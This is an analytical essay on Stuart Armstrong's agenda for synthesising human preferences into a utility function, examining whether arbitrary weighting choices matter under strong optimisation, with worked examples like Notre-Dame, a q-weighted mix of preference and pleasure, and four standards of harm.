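# Arbitrary choices in synthesising human values: do they matter under strong optimisation?

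## Where a synthesis of preferences needs arbitrary choices

Preference synthesis combines a person's many preferences into one utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a single number. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out a detailed version in a 2019 research agenda for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A person's preferences contradict one another and leave a great deal open, so anyone who builds a utility function from them has to make some choices on the person's behalf. Armstrong hopes that these choices matter little, but critics fear that a powerful AI would turn small differences between them into very different futures.

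*Simple and composite partial preferences*, an online post, uses the example of the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which threatened a relic that believers hold to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all ten die. The post gives two quick reactions: that no mere object of sentimental value is worth a human life, and that millions have worshipped this relic, so saving it is well worth ten lives. Many people would be drawn to both. Suppose one of them has put an AI in charge of the fire brigade.

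The AI has to assign a number to each outcome. Suppose it gives 0 to losing the relic with everyone alive, r to saving the relic with everyone alive, and −d to losing both the relic and the ten firefighters. Sending them in then has an expected utility of 0.9r − 0.1d, which is above zero exactly when r is more than a ninth of d. An AI that values the relic at 10% of the badness of ten deaths therefore keeps the firefighters outside, while one that values it at 12% sends them in. There may be nothing in the person's mind that favours one figure over the other. If so, picking the figure is an arbitrary choice, meaning a decision that neither the person's preferences nor their preferences about those preferences ("meta-preferences") can settle. Both figures lead to an admissible utility function, meaning one that the procedure could produce, depending on how it makes its arbitrary choices.

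Maximising a utility function means picking the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number where the outcome is uncertain. Strong optimisation is maximisation over a very large set of outcomes by something with the power to bring about whichever scores highest. The fire example has two options, while a strong optimiser might choose among all the ways a civilisation could go. A familiar hazard is the Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it, as when a school paid by test results teaches little beyond the test. Preference synthesis adds a complication, because the person has no finished utility function in their head for the synthesised one to diverge from.

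### Why build a utility function at all

Armstrong agrees that human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but he wants one anyway, mainly for stability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the agenda, he describes someone who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and who would swap back to the mousse if they did not notice the circle. What this person ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects people who can edit their own minds to come under pressure to remove circular preferences, and he points to investment bankers who have already trained themselves to come close to maximising expected money. If preferences are going to drift towards a utility function anyway, he would rather fix a good one at the start. The agenda's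 other reason is that a utility function is easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal.

He also thinks that the format loses nothing in principle, because a utility function can be as complicated as anyone likes. Even a morality of strict rules fits, with 1 for obeying every rule and 0 for breaking any. That may be right about what an agent ends up choosing, but a utility function also compares every pair of outcomes, because of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. This includes pairs that the person has never compared and perhaps could not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects on this ground that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values have no common measure. Other formats can leave such pairs uncompared. A reader of *Toy model piece #1*, one of the worked examples that followed the agenda, suggested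 CP-nets, a notation for preferences of the form "all else equal, I prefer this", but noted that they do not turn into a utility function. Armstrong wants the missing comparisons filled in, and most of the arbitrary choices come from doing so.

This is why Armstrong calls the result constructed rather than discovered. Observation alone could not produce it. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot reveal what an agent wants when nobody knows how rational the agent is, even if one favours the simplest explanation. A chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Somebody therefore has to add an assumption about where preferences reside. Armstrong places them in people's mental models, and he acknowledges in the agenda that nothing in the universe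 forces this choice. Some moral realists hold that a correct utility function already exists, but he replies that they offer no effective method for finding it.

He also doesn't want to let people reflect until their views become fully consistent and then adopt the result. In the interview he warns that completely flat or very simple preferences are easily consistent, and that a person's views could change a great deal before they became so. He would rather keep the inconsistencies and aim for an adequate result, one that avoids disaster and is clearly acceptable, though perhaps not the best.

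### From mental models to a single number

The procedure begins with partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within someone's mental model, between situations that differ in only one aspect, such as going to the cinema with a friend rather than alone. *Toy model piece #4* gives an early formal version, which splits the description of a world into a foreground y and a background z. Someone who prefers y⁺ to y⁻ ranks the world (y⁺, z) above the world (y⁻, z) for every background z. The AI finds these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because long questioning can create new preferences. It also records a weight for each preference, which is how strongly the person feels about it.

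Designers must decide how to word the questions and over what period to collect the answers, because a short period captures passing urges and a long one lets in drift and manipulation. They must also decide what counts as "the rest", meaning everything about a society other than its population. *Toy model piece #4* illustrates the problem with an idyllic village, a population confined to Earth and a civilisation spread across the stars. The village can hold perhaps thousands of people, Earth perhaps trillions, and the third vastly more. Each can grow up to its own limit and remain the same kind of society, but no single split into population and everything else covers all three.

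The next step is symbol grounding, which means working out what the concepts in a mental model refer to. Armstrong treats this as an empirical matter. If a pattern of brain activity is supposed to represent hunger but predicts sex instead of eating, the hypothesis is wrong. He denies that the resulting concepts are arbitrary, and for ordinary life that seems fair. "Cinema" has no sharp definition, yet a dark room with a projector is plainly more of a cinema than an empty patch of the Sahara. Concepts are harder to apply in unusual cases, where features that normally go together separate. *Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, describes a robot that sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) from "rubes" (red cubes) and then encounters a purple icosahedron. Its colour is exactly halfway between the two, and its shape is roundish like an egg but has the sharp edges of a cube. This robot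 happens to care most about edges after colour, so it classes the object as closer to a rube, but a robot with other associations could just as well call it a blegg.

The third stage groups similar partial preferences and extends them to all possible worlds. Grouping matters because it decides what a preference is about. The agenda suggests that a fear of being mugged might generalise to a fear of pain, violence, violation and theft. If it were grouped under "loss of property" instead, it would extend quite differently. Another example is a preference for "natural" things, since the word has no clear meaning in a world of engineered organisms. Armstrong would fall back on what the word suggests to people who use it (healthy, traditional, non-polluting), because those ideas are easier to apply in unfamiliar worlds. Suppose selective breeding produces exactly the plant that genetic engineering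 would have produced. Someone who dislikes a particular laboratory technique can accept the plant, but someone wary of that whole kind of tinkering cannot. A person who has only ever said "natural" may not have decided which of these views they hold.

Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He regards the first three problems as relatively easy to deal with and worries most about the fourth. Underdefined preferences don't settle how some outcomes compare, even when all the facts are known. In the worked example, the sorting robot meets a mild case when purple cubes turn up, and its preferences can be extended in three ways. It can ignore the purple cubes, which requires a sharp line between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube; treat them as partial rubes and scale down the reward; or start using two intermediate bins. Armstrong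 thinks the choice depends on how machine learning happens to extrapolate, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences.

The difference affects behaviour. Later in the example, the conveyor belt fills with objects that glow, float or change shape, and the robot can press a button to stop them coming. A robot that ignores everything unfamiliar gains nothing by pressing it. A cautious robot that counts strange objects as partly rubes, and loses points whenever a rube leaves the room on the belt, might well press it. Armstrong was still working on extension years later, and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) he predicted that if an AI's model of the world changes while its goals keep their naive original definitions, things will "go hideously wrong".

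Extension also has to give numbers to worlds that no preference connects. *Toy model piece #1*, a version that Armstrong has since replaced, grouped worlds that a person had ranked against each other into chains, and gave each chain evenly spaced numbers centred on zero. A reader pointed out that a chain of good worlds (everyone fed and housed, with more or less friendship) then has the same average as a chain of bad ones (extreme poverty, with a better or worse safety net). Armstrong replied that the person surely has a third preference, which ranks extreme poverty below having one's needs met. That preference would solve the problem if it exists and the AI finds it.

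Another reader objected that the rule's values depend on how many options a chain contains. If one chain is A < B < C < D and another, unconnected to it, is X < Y < Z, the rule gives the first chain the values −3, −1, 1, 3 and the second −2, 0, 2, so D beats Z. Adding two near-copies of X, each very slightly worse than X and differing from it by the position of one atom, gives the second chain five members with values −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, so Z beats D. Armstrong's answer was to treat the weak preference about atoms as a separate partial preference with a tiny weight, which puts D back above Z. But the ranking of D and Z then depends on a decision the person never made about what counts as one preference.

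The next step in the agenda is normalisation, which puts all these extended preferences on a common scale. A utility function has no natural unit, since multiplying all its values by a thousand leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. But the ranking produced by a sum of several functions depends on their units, so the designer must pick a rule for scaling them. At the time of the interview, Armstrong was using a rule that assigns 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the average outcome. He said he had found several acceptable rules, but no intrinsically good one with all the formal properties one would want.

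Once preferences are scaled, they have to be combined. By default the agenda multiplies preferences about the world by their weights and adds them up, on the theory that people's wishes rarely oppose each other exactly and a sum will find the compromise. Its example is an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, seem more fragile to Armstrong. For these he suggests a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on the lowest score but still counts the others. The two methods can disagree even in simple cases. If one life scores 10 and 1 on two preferences and another scores 5 and 5, the sum ranks the first higher and a minimum ranks the second higher. Addition itself also needed repair, since *Toy model piece #5* reports that the earlier rule of normalising and adding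 could give A and B the same utility even though the only direct comparison between them ranked A higher.

Last, meta-preferences adjust the weights. For example, a person's wish to be more generous raises the weight of their generous preferences. The sorting robot has one meta-preference for treating rubes and bleggs alike and another for counting only what happens at the bins. The second removes every value that the procedure had attached to the conveyor belt. Meta-preferences can also conflict. One person can hold "I want a simple moral system" and "value is fragile and needs preserving" about equally strongly. The agenda therefore needs an order in which each meta-preference acts only on those below it, and it uses its standard method to combine people's views about the method, even when those views reject it. If the robot wants uncertain preferences to count for less, the effect depends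 on how that wish compares with the default weight of the standard procedure. The designer has to supply this default weight because nobody can learn it by asking the robot.

A sympathetic critique, *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, argues that this approach has too many hand-designed parts and should leave more of the work to large models and computing power. It urges particular caution about the last stage, since people often state principles about their own reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. That second concern seems right. But using a bigger model would move the arbitrary choices into the training without removing them. Armstrong made a similar point in the interview, when his host brought up raw computation's record of beating human design. Designers of an image classifier can check its answers against the right ones, but designers synthesising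 a person's values have no ideal outcome to compare with, so they cannot learn from more data how strongly to simplify those values.

### What a tie can hide

Giving two outcomes the same number is correct when they are equally good. Two identical banknotes are equally good, for example, and the owner loses nothing by tossing a coin between them. But when a person cannot say which of two outcomes is better, the outcomes may not be equal. Philosophers test for this with the argument from small improvement. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces it to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and sets it out with a case from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone is choosing between a career in law (a) and one in philosophy (b), and neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the legal salary gives a third option, a⁺, which is clearly better than a. If a and b were exactly equal,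 a⁺ would also be better than b. Many people still cannot choose between a⁺ and b, so a and b were not equal, and the comparison is unsettled.

Raleigh objects that the argument relies on transitivity, here the principle that whatever beats one of two equals beats the other. Somebody who insists that any two options must be better, worse or equal can instead conclude that a and b are equal and transitivity fails. Raleigh is right about the logic, and he cites a survey by Messerli and Reuter in which most people seem to violate transitivity in this way. But a utility function cannot violate transitivity, because both principles hold for numbers. If U(a) = U(b) and U(a⁺) is higher than U(a), then U(a⁺) is also higher than U(b), so $1,000 is enough to make law rank higher. No assignment of numbers reproduces all of the person's judgements, so the objection does not undermine the test for anyone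 who plans to write down a utility function.

It does not explain why a comparison is unsettled. The person may simply lack information, or "better career" may be too vague to cover the case. Chang's view is that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The explanation matters because if more facts would settle the question, the AI should find them, and no arbitrary choice is needed. Chang answers the ignorance explanation with an example, which Goodman (2021) defends in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A diner is choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. The diner has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to them, yet adding whipped cream to the pie may still not settle the choice. Goodman concludes that in such cases a person has to commit to one option, and that an AI cannot and should not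 do it for them. The example does not fully support that conclusion, since a diner might be glad to let the waiter pick. It does count against presenting the result of a synthesis as what the diner wanted all along.

A conflict between preferences can look the same from outside as a missing preference. If the risk at Notre-Dame fell from 10% to 9.9%, someone torn between the relic and the firefighters would probably stay torn, so by the small-improvement test the two options were never equal. This person has two strong preferences that conflict, but no rate at which to trade one against the other. In an example from Armstrong's interview, a dubious politician wins an election and starts to behave like an autocrat. If this counts as tyranny, people should resist it, but if it counts as democracy going through a bad patch, they should endure it and fight it at the ballot box. Armstrong thinks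 someone who has never considered such a case has no partial preference about it. The test gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the underlying mental models. The Notre-Dame case requires choosing a weight, whereas the politician's case requires deciding how far a concept extends. A program that assigns two equal numbers in both cases loses this difference, and any trivial bonus on one side will then decide the choice.

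Armstrong acknowledges that his procedure has "many degrees of freedom" of this kind, and writes that "it's hoped that they don't matter much", so long as every version avoids disaster. In the Notre-Dame case, a difference of two percentage points in the value of a relic was enough to send ten people into a burning cathedral, and the AI had only two options. It is unclear whether the hope is sound for an AI that can choose among all the futures within its reach.

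## The case that arbitrary choices do little harm, and how harm could be judged

Armstrong's main reason for optimism is an example with one arbitrary choice in it. Let Up be a utility function that expresses a person's preferences, and let Uh be one that measures their pleasure. An AI maximises the mixture

U(q) = q·Up + (1 − q)·Uh

where q is a weight between 0% and 100% that somebody has to pick. Up takes a simple view of preferences, on which anything people choose is fine. It can conflict with pleasure because people sometimes get stuck in misery and still won't choose a way out, as in some forms of depression. If a pill could make everyone happy while they carried on doing what they wanted, the AI could maximise both parts at once and q would make no difference, so Armstrong leaves that case aside.

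With q at 5%, Armstrong expects people to be happy and to get what they want as long as it doesn't make them unhappy. At 95%, they get whatever they want unless it makes them hugely miserable. Over the whole future of the universe these are very different outcomes, but he thinks both are okay, and far better than what an AI would produce by maximising a random utility function. The extremes are dangerous. At q = 0, people are happy but have no say in anything. At q = 100%, they might get everything they choose and be miserable forever, protected only by the fact that their preferences probably include some pleasure. Armstrong says few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q within the middle range.

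Armstrong gave a rougher version of this argument in his Future of Life Institute interview about his agenda. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Someone drawn to both might call themselves half one and half the other, without meaning exactly half. Armstrong accepts that a powerful AI would build very different worlds for a 45/55 mix, a 50/50 mix and a 55/45 mix, and that each world would be very bad by the standards of the other two mixes. He says the person would still find all three about equally okay, then corrects himself. They would find all three unacceptable, because a mix of two theories leaves out everything else they care about, but the point is supposed to hold once all their preferences are included. So the outcome can change a lot while its quality, judged by people's current preferences, hardly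 changes.

He also treats this as a test. If a small change to the synthesis leads to a disaster, he says, something has gone wrong with the whole approach. The test is a good one, but proposing it doesn't show that the synthesis would pass.

### Whether 5% is already too close to zero

The computer engineer Wei Dai found the example too vague. If a q close to 0 is a disaster, he asked, why isn't 5% close enough? He also asked how far Up would fall if q went from 100% to 5%. If it fell by half, and Up turned out to be the correct utility function, setting q to 5% would be equivalent to accepting a 50% risk of existential catastrophe.

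If the best future by Up scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a certain 50 has the same expected utility as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. The equivalent risk depends on extinction's score. If extinction scores −100, a certain 50 matches a gamble with a 25% chance of extinction, because 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. That is still an enormous risk to take because of a badly chosen weight, so Dai's worry still applies.

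An example with invented numbers shows why 5% could be uncomfortably close to the limit. Suppose the AI has five possible futures, each scored out of 100 for preference satisfaction and, separately, for pleasure.

| Future | Up | Uh | U(5%) | U(50%) | U(95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pleasure | 0 | 100 | 95.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Comfortable | 50 | 98 | 95.6 | 74 | 52.4 |
| Balanced | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 80 | 80.0 |
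| Self-directed | 98 | 50 | 52.4 | 74 | 95.6 |
| Pure preference | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 50 | 95.0 |

At q = 5% the AI picks the comfortable future, which has half the maximum Up, as in Dai's example, but beats pure pleasure by only 0.6. At this weight a point of pleasure counts as much as 19 points of preference satisfaction (0.95 divided by 0.05). If the comfortable future offered 97 points of pleasure instead of 98, the AI would choose pure pleasure, and people would have no say in anything. With these five futures the switch happens at a q of about 3.8%. With a different set it might happen at 1% or 20%, so a q of 5% isn't inherently safe.

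Armstrong replied that he found it hard to make sense of Up being "the correct utility function". People have a bit of Up and a bit of Uh, and no value of q is the true one. They can only assess q with their other preferences, which are underdefined too. He agreed that his argument was vague and tried to make it more precise. People seem to mind losing a preference much more than they enjoy gaining one, and they usually understand the loss more clearly. Maximising a single preference tends to push the others to extreme values. A weighted mix, or a smooth minimum, therefore represents people better than any one preference does, and designers should avoid weights at which some preference counts for nothing. There might be a formal system in which one of those extremes is "correct", but it would have to reject the preferences that people have today, and Armstrong sees no reason to follow it.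 He cares most that each preference gets "some positive traction in our future".

He is right that Dai's calculation assumes something false about a person who cares about both pleasure and preferences. But the objection works without that assumption. The comfortable future scores 52.4 by U(95%), when the best available is 95.6, and U(95%) is one of the functions that Armstrong himself considers acceptable. The remark about traction also has a gap in it, because a positive weight in a sum does not guarantee a positive amount in the world. At q = 3% preferences have a positive weight, and the AI still chooses the future in which nobody gets what they want. A smooth minimum would avoid this, but it is a different rule, and someone would have to choose it. (The percentages also mean little until Up and Uh have a common scale.)

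The example leaves open the choice of Up as well as q. Another reader pointed out that many different functions are candidates for Up, since they all generalise a person's behaviour to new situations about equally well.

### Whether the preferences protect themselves

Besides the weights, Armstrong relies on the fact that a synthesis of all a person's preferences includes the ones that would label an outcome a disaster. In his example, preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth combine badly and extrapolate to killing everyone. But nearly everyone also has a strong preference against killing everyone, which pushes the synthesis away from that result. More generally, narrow preferences have to fit with very broad ones, which rule out many outcomes.

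This seems a real safeguard where the broad preference is strong and its meaning is clear. It is weaker elsewhere, partly because Armstrong wants to give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, which include many disasters. His reason is that people are unfamiliar with such situations and their concepts may not apply there. He partly compensates by suggesting a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations. Whether that is enough depends on how large the other weights are, and designers choose some of those arbitrarily.

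In the Future of Life Institute interview he says he would rather avoid such territory, because a large loss seems more likely there than a large gain. He doesn't object to advanced technology, and the world of *Star Trek* counts as an ordinary human world for this purpose because its writers built it from concepts their audience already had. In his example of a world where the concepts fail, somebody has bred a subspecies of humans to be slaves, and they very strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. People's intuitions about slavery assume coercion, and people also expect what someone wants to stay fairly close to what they enjoy.

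The slaves are a difficult case for the mixture. At q = 95%, the AI satisfies any preference that doesn't cause huge misery. The slaves' lives have little enjoyment but aren't hugely miserable, so the slavery continues. Many people would call that a disaster, while others would hesitate to overrule what the slaves want. When it is unclear whether an outcome is a disaster, a preference against disasters can't protect anyone from it.

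Armstrong also questions his own argument by asking by what criterion anyone could call the result a failure if the synthesised function contains all of a person's preferences. He answers that some concerns don't fit the format of partial preferences, such as the fear of a "siren world", which looks wonderful to people who inspect it but is terrible underneath. Forcing such a concern into that format might lose its point, especially when people only half understand it. He therefore allows designers a small set of outside criteria, which they or an AI can use to check the result, and he thinks a final judge with a veto could be a sensible precaution. That would limit the damage from a bad choice to whatever the judge fails to notice. It also means that the synthesised function isn't the final standard for what counts as harm.

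### Whether a capable AI would notice the failure

The ideal synthesis would draw on millions of answers to questions that nobody has asked, so a real AI could only approximate it. Armstrong expects the approximation to differ greatly from the ideal function in a formal sense but still lead to a world that the ideal function ranks highly. Suppose an AI considers ending all meaningful human contact, because contact is sometimes painful and people dislike pain. Anyone can see that most people's preferences don't endorse total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI would see it too and avoid the mistake. Armstrong says that arguments of this type need care, but he finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would recognise and a smart AI would not.

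A reader of the agenda objected that the synthesis seemed to be a separate algorithm that hands the AI a finished utility function, so the AI's intelligence couldn't improve the synthesis. Armstrong replied that the AI would approximate an ideal synthesis. Designers would give it a definition of that ideal, a way of connecting the definition's terms to the world, and valid methods of approximation. The reader accepted that if the ideal synthesis is a good definition of human preferences, a capable AI can approximate it without making mistakes that people could identify. The reader then asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal captures what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda and said that more research was needed.

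Under that condition, the argument covers mistakes in calculation but not arbitrary choices. An AI with q = 5% has made no mistake when it builds the comfortable future. It may fully understand that people would have preferred more say in their lives, but that is a reason for it to act differently only if its utility function already gives their objection enough weight.

In a related argument, Armstrong says that an AI that knows people would hate to lose something important will try to preserve anything that might be valuable until it works out what they want. This makes sense when there is something to work out. But if the person's preferences leave q open, more observation will not reveal its value, and the AI must eventually pick one or remain cautious forever. Armstrong could answer that people may form a preference about q in the meantime, but that preference would depend partly on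 how the AI presents the question, which is a kind of influence he wants to prevent.

### What it costs to keep a quirk

A synthesis has to separate real preferences from biases, and people's views often don't settle which is which, so some choices about what to leave out are arbitrary. Armstrong tends to keep doubtful cases, because he is more afraid of losing a valid preference than of promoting a bias. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence* he argues that keeping them also does little harm.

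Armstrong's analogy is a government that caps the price of bread. If it does this once and then leaves the market alone, bakers gradually make smaller loaves and sell more cake or cake-like products. Bakers and customers lose a little, but much less than if they hadn't adapted. A government that kept responding with rules on loaf size, then quality, then the price of cake, could enforce its cap, but at a much higher cost. He thinks human quirks resemble the single rule because they are inconsistent and don't generalise well, so an AI can satisfy them and get on with everything else.

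Existing institutions already accommodate some human quirks. People dislike weighing lives against each other, but health systems do it routinely through bureaucratic procedures that spare any individual from feeling responsible for the decision. The fear of terrorism currently takes more resources to accommodate. Armstrong imagines an AI that has to keep people alive and also respect this fear. It would put on whatever displays of security best made people feel safer, while diverting as few resources as possible from preventing other deaths. As the AI became more powerful, such accommodations would take up a smaller share of its resources.

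One commenter found the bread example worrying because an AI that can get around biases can also get around genuine preferences. Armstrong answered that it "routes around" them but also satisfies them. He compared a quirk to a customer's wish for something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon. A shop can satisfy that wish by stocking only sweet things and keeping the customer out for that hour.

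His reply works for the sweet shop, where the customer loses nothing that matters. It is less reassuring about the terrorism case. If someone's fear is partly a belief that deliberate murder is worse than accidental death, a display that calms them doesn't address that belief. The bread cap is another example. If the government wanted poor families to have enough bread, smaller loaves defeated that purpose even though they complied with the cap. The analogy supports the claim that adding a preference interferes little with the *other* preferences. How well the added preference is served depends on how the synthesis has interpreted it, and a powerful AI will find the easiest way to meet that interpretation. Armstrong calls his argument "reasoning by weak analogy", which seems about right. It gives a modest reason to keep a doubtful preference, but little help in deciding how to interpret it.

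### Imprecise people and precise measures

Dai refers to a correct utility function in his objection, while Armstrong refers to disasters and acceptable outcomes in his replies. If no q is the true one, it is unclear what a bad q is wrong about.

Welfare economists have a version of this problem, because they want to measure how well off people are by their own standards, and people choose inconsistently. A common response is "preference purification", in which the economist works out the consistent preferences that a person ought to have and treats departures from them as mistakes. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, objects to this even assuming that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. A person may have several ways to become consistent, and there may be nothing in their mind that favours one over the others. In that case, their welfare is indeterminate within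 some range until they settle on one.

One of her examples is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices about lotteries with 100 tickets. In the first, option B pays €250 million whichever ticket comes up. Under option A, 89 of the tickets pay that same sum, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. In the second, ten tickets pay €1.25 billion under option C, and eleven pay €250 million under option D. People often choose B and then C. Write u for the utility of money in millions, with u(0) = 0. Preferring B to A requires

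u(250) > 0.89·u(250) + 0.10·u(1250), or 0.11·u(250) > 0.10·u(1250).

Preferring C to D requires the reverse, 0.10·u(1250) > 0.11·u(250). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. The person can become consistent by switching from C to D, which is more cautious, or from B to A, which is less cautious. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which change better reflects the person. A synthesis must still choose one, and an AI acting on it would then accept or refuse such gambles on the person's behalf for as long as it runs.

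She also doubts that such choices stay neutral in practice. Advocates of "nudging" tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier of two foods, and one sophisticated method for correcting risky choices imposes neutrality towards risk. In both cases analysts fill the gap with their own values but still present the result as what the person wanted. Overly precise measures can also lead officials to correct people who have made no mistake. Someone who keeps changing their mind between two flats, and loses nothing by it, isn't acting against their own interests if those interests don't favour either flat.

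Armstrong mostly avoids the fallacy, because he says openly that he is constructing a utility function. But he is still affected by Thoma's further point that a person can adopt precise preferences for making choices while their underlying desires remain vague, in which case their welfare arguably remains indeterminate. The same should apply when an AI supplies the precision. The finished utility function therefore can't be used to judge how well its designers chose. For example, the comfortable future is the best available according to U(5%), while the self-directed future is best according to U(95%).

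In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of online posts, Charlie Steiner tries to describe the Goodhart effect without assuming true values. He treats preferences as part of a model that someone uses to understand a person, and different models of the same person lead to different inferred values. In the concluding post, *Goodhart*, he reinterprets the theoretical arguments about stand-ins and true values as arguments about how sets of inferred values diverge from each other. He adds that this relative version resembles the ordinary Goodhart effect only on easy problems.

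A reader of the series replied that if true values don't exist, the difficulty may get worse rather than go away. Someone else has argued more bluntly that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. That goes too far, because an outcome can be bad according to two models of a person even if neither is the true model, and the person can object to how an AI has modelled them. Steiner relies on objections to the modelling. The bad behaviours he lists include modelling people in ways that go against their meta-preferences, settling disagreements between models in ways they dislike, and pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences. He acknowledges and accepts that this is circular, since people's meta-preferences are themselves part of what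 the AI has to model.

### Four standards of harm

Several standards for judging harm are still available when there is no true utility function. The five futures in the table show that these standards give different answers about q = 5% and q = 95%.

Under a **disaster floor**, a choice is harmful only if it leads to an outcome below some minimum. Armstrong uses this standard when he calls an outcome adequate. Suppose the floor is a score of 30 for both preference satisfaction and pleasure. The comfortable future (50 and 98) and the self-directed future (98 and 50) pass, and the two pure futures fail, which matches his verdict on the middle and the ends. But someone has to set the floor. At 60, the comfortable and self-directed futures would fail too, and people who disagree about the willing slaves disagree about where to set it. A floor also doesn't distinguish between outcomes above it,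 so a future with scores of 45 and 45 would pass even if the AI could have produced 80 and 80.

**Regret** measures how much worse an outcome is than the best available one, according to a given utility function. The comfortable future has a regret of 95.6 − 52.4 = 43.2 under U(95%), and the self-directed future has the same regret under U(5%). If every q from 5% to 95% is admissible, both choices are therefore harmful by this standard. These are the largest regrets for the two futures over that range, because each future's score changes linearly with q, so regret is greatest at one end. The balanced future does better, with a regret of at most 15.6.

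The obvious objection is that this counts every admissible function in full, even though the person may feel only a slight pull towards U(95%). The range of admissible weights also matters a lot. If only weights from 45% to 55% are admissible, the comfortable future's largest regret falls to 8.4. Some regret is unavoidable whenever admissible functions rank different futures best, so it makes more sense to measure how much of it a better choice would have avoided, which here is 27.6 points (43.2 minus 15.6).

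**Dominance** counts an outcome as harmful only if some available alternative is better by every admissible function. Neither 5% nor 95% can fail this test. The comfortable future is the best one by U(5%), so nothing beats it by every function, and the same goes for the self-directed future and U(95%). No admissible function can fail, provided the AI finds an outcome that the function ranks above all others. Even q = 0 would pass if somebody declared it admissible. The test does catch waste, such as the future with scores of 45 and 45, which is worse than the balanced one whatever q is. It would also catch the loss to someone who paid a fee every time they switched flats and ended up back in the first flat with less money.

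Thoma discusses a similar approach in welfare economics. A framework by the economists Bernheim and Rangel ranks one option above another when people consistently prefer it across contexts, and otherwise leaves the ranking open. The other broad option she describes is to keep precise measures and admit that they no longer rest only on what people want for themselves. She considers the choice between these options partly moral and political. Bernheim and Rangel's framework suits a government deciding when to interfere, because the government can leave people alone where the ranking is open. An AI shaping the whole future has to bring about some outcome even where the ranking is open, and dominance doesn't help it choose which.

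The fourth standard is **the person's own meta-preferences**, which can distinguish q = 5% from q = 95%. Someone who believes their decisions should count for more than their comfort has grounds to object to q = 5% but not to q = 95%. Someone who has been through a depression and wants protection from the choices they made during it may feel the opposite.

| Standard | q = 5% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|
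| Disaster floor of 30 on both scores | harmless | harmless |
| Regret, with every q from 5% to 95% admissible | harmful (up to 43.2) | harmful (up to 43.2) |
| Dominance | harmless | harmless |
| Meta-preferences of someone who puts decisions above comfort | harmful | harmless |

This last standard has a catch. If the person's meta-preferences rule out 5%, then 5% was never admissible, and the synthesis was wrong to include it. That leaves objections people form after seeing the result, and objections to how somebody made the choice. Thoma's complaint about analysts who slip in their own values is of the second kind, and it can be justified even when the outcome is excellent.

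People's meta-preferences may not be a good way to judge harm either. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* warns that some of the principles people state about their own reasoning would be disastrous in practice, and that extra steps of such reasoning make an untrustworthy AI even less trustworthy. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expects people to reject almost any synthesis of their values simply because a machine made it and handed it to them. If that reaction counts, every value of q is harmful, including the one the person would have picked for themselves.

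For strong optimisation, regret seems the most informative of the four, as long as the floor still rules out catastrophes. Armstrong may well be right that every q between 5% and 95% avoids disaster, but an AI could still lose nearly half of the value achievable under one reasonable reading of a person's values. How often that happens depends on which futures are available and how much of one value must be given up to gain more of another.

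## When a small change in the utility function moves the best outcome far

A mathematical bound gives Armstrong's hope some support. Suppose two utility functions, u and v, never differ by more than a small number ε on any outcome that an AI can reach. An AI that maximises v then loses at most 2ε as measured by u. If both functions run from 0 to 100 and never differ by more than one point, the loss is at most two points, however powerful the AI is and however strange the outcome it picks.

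The proof takes three lines. Let A be the best outcome by u and B the best outcome by v. Then

u(B) ≥ v(B) − ε, because the functions are close at B;

v(B) ≥ v(A), because B is the best outcome by v;

v(A) ≥ u(A) − ε, because the functions are close at A.

Together these give u(B) ≥ u(A) − 2ε. The result also covers gambles, since if two functions are within ε of each other on every outcome, their averages are also within ε. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove a version for reward functions, which score an AI agent at every step instead of once at the end. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar proof, in which the difference between the two functions is multiplied by a constant that can be large. If two reward functions differ by ε at every step, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, their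 totals can differ by ε + 0.99ε + 0.99²ε + ..., which is 100ε. The regret can then reach 200ε.

The bound limits the loss in score, but A and B may still have nothing in common. In the Notre-Dame example, valuing the relic at 12% instead of 10% of the badness of ten deaths reversed the decision about the firefighters. If the badness of ten deaths is 1, then under the 10% function sending them in scores 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 = −0.01 and keeping them out scores 0. The regret from sending them in is about a tenth of one death. Someone with no preference between 10% and 12% has little reason to complain about either decision, at least before anyone knows the outcome.

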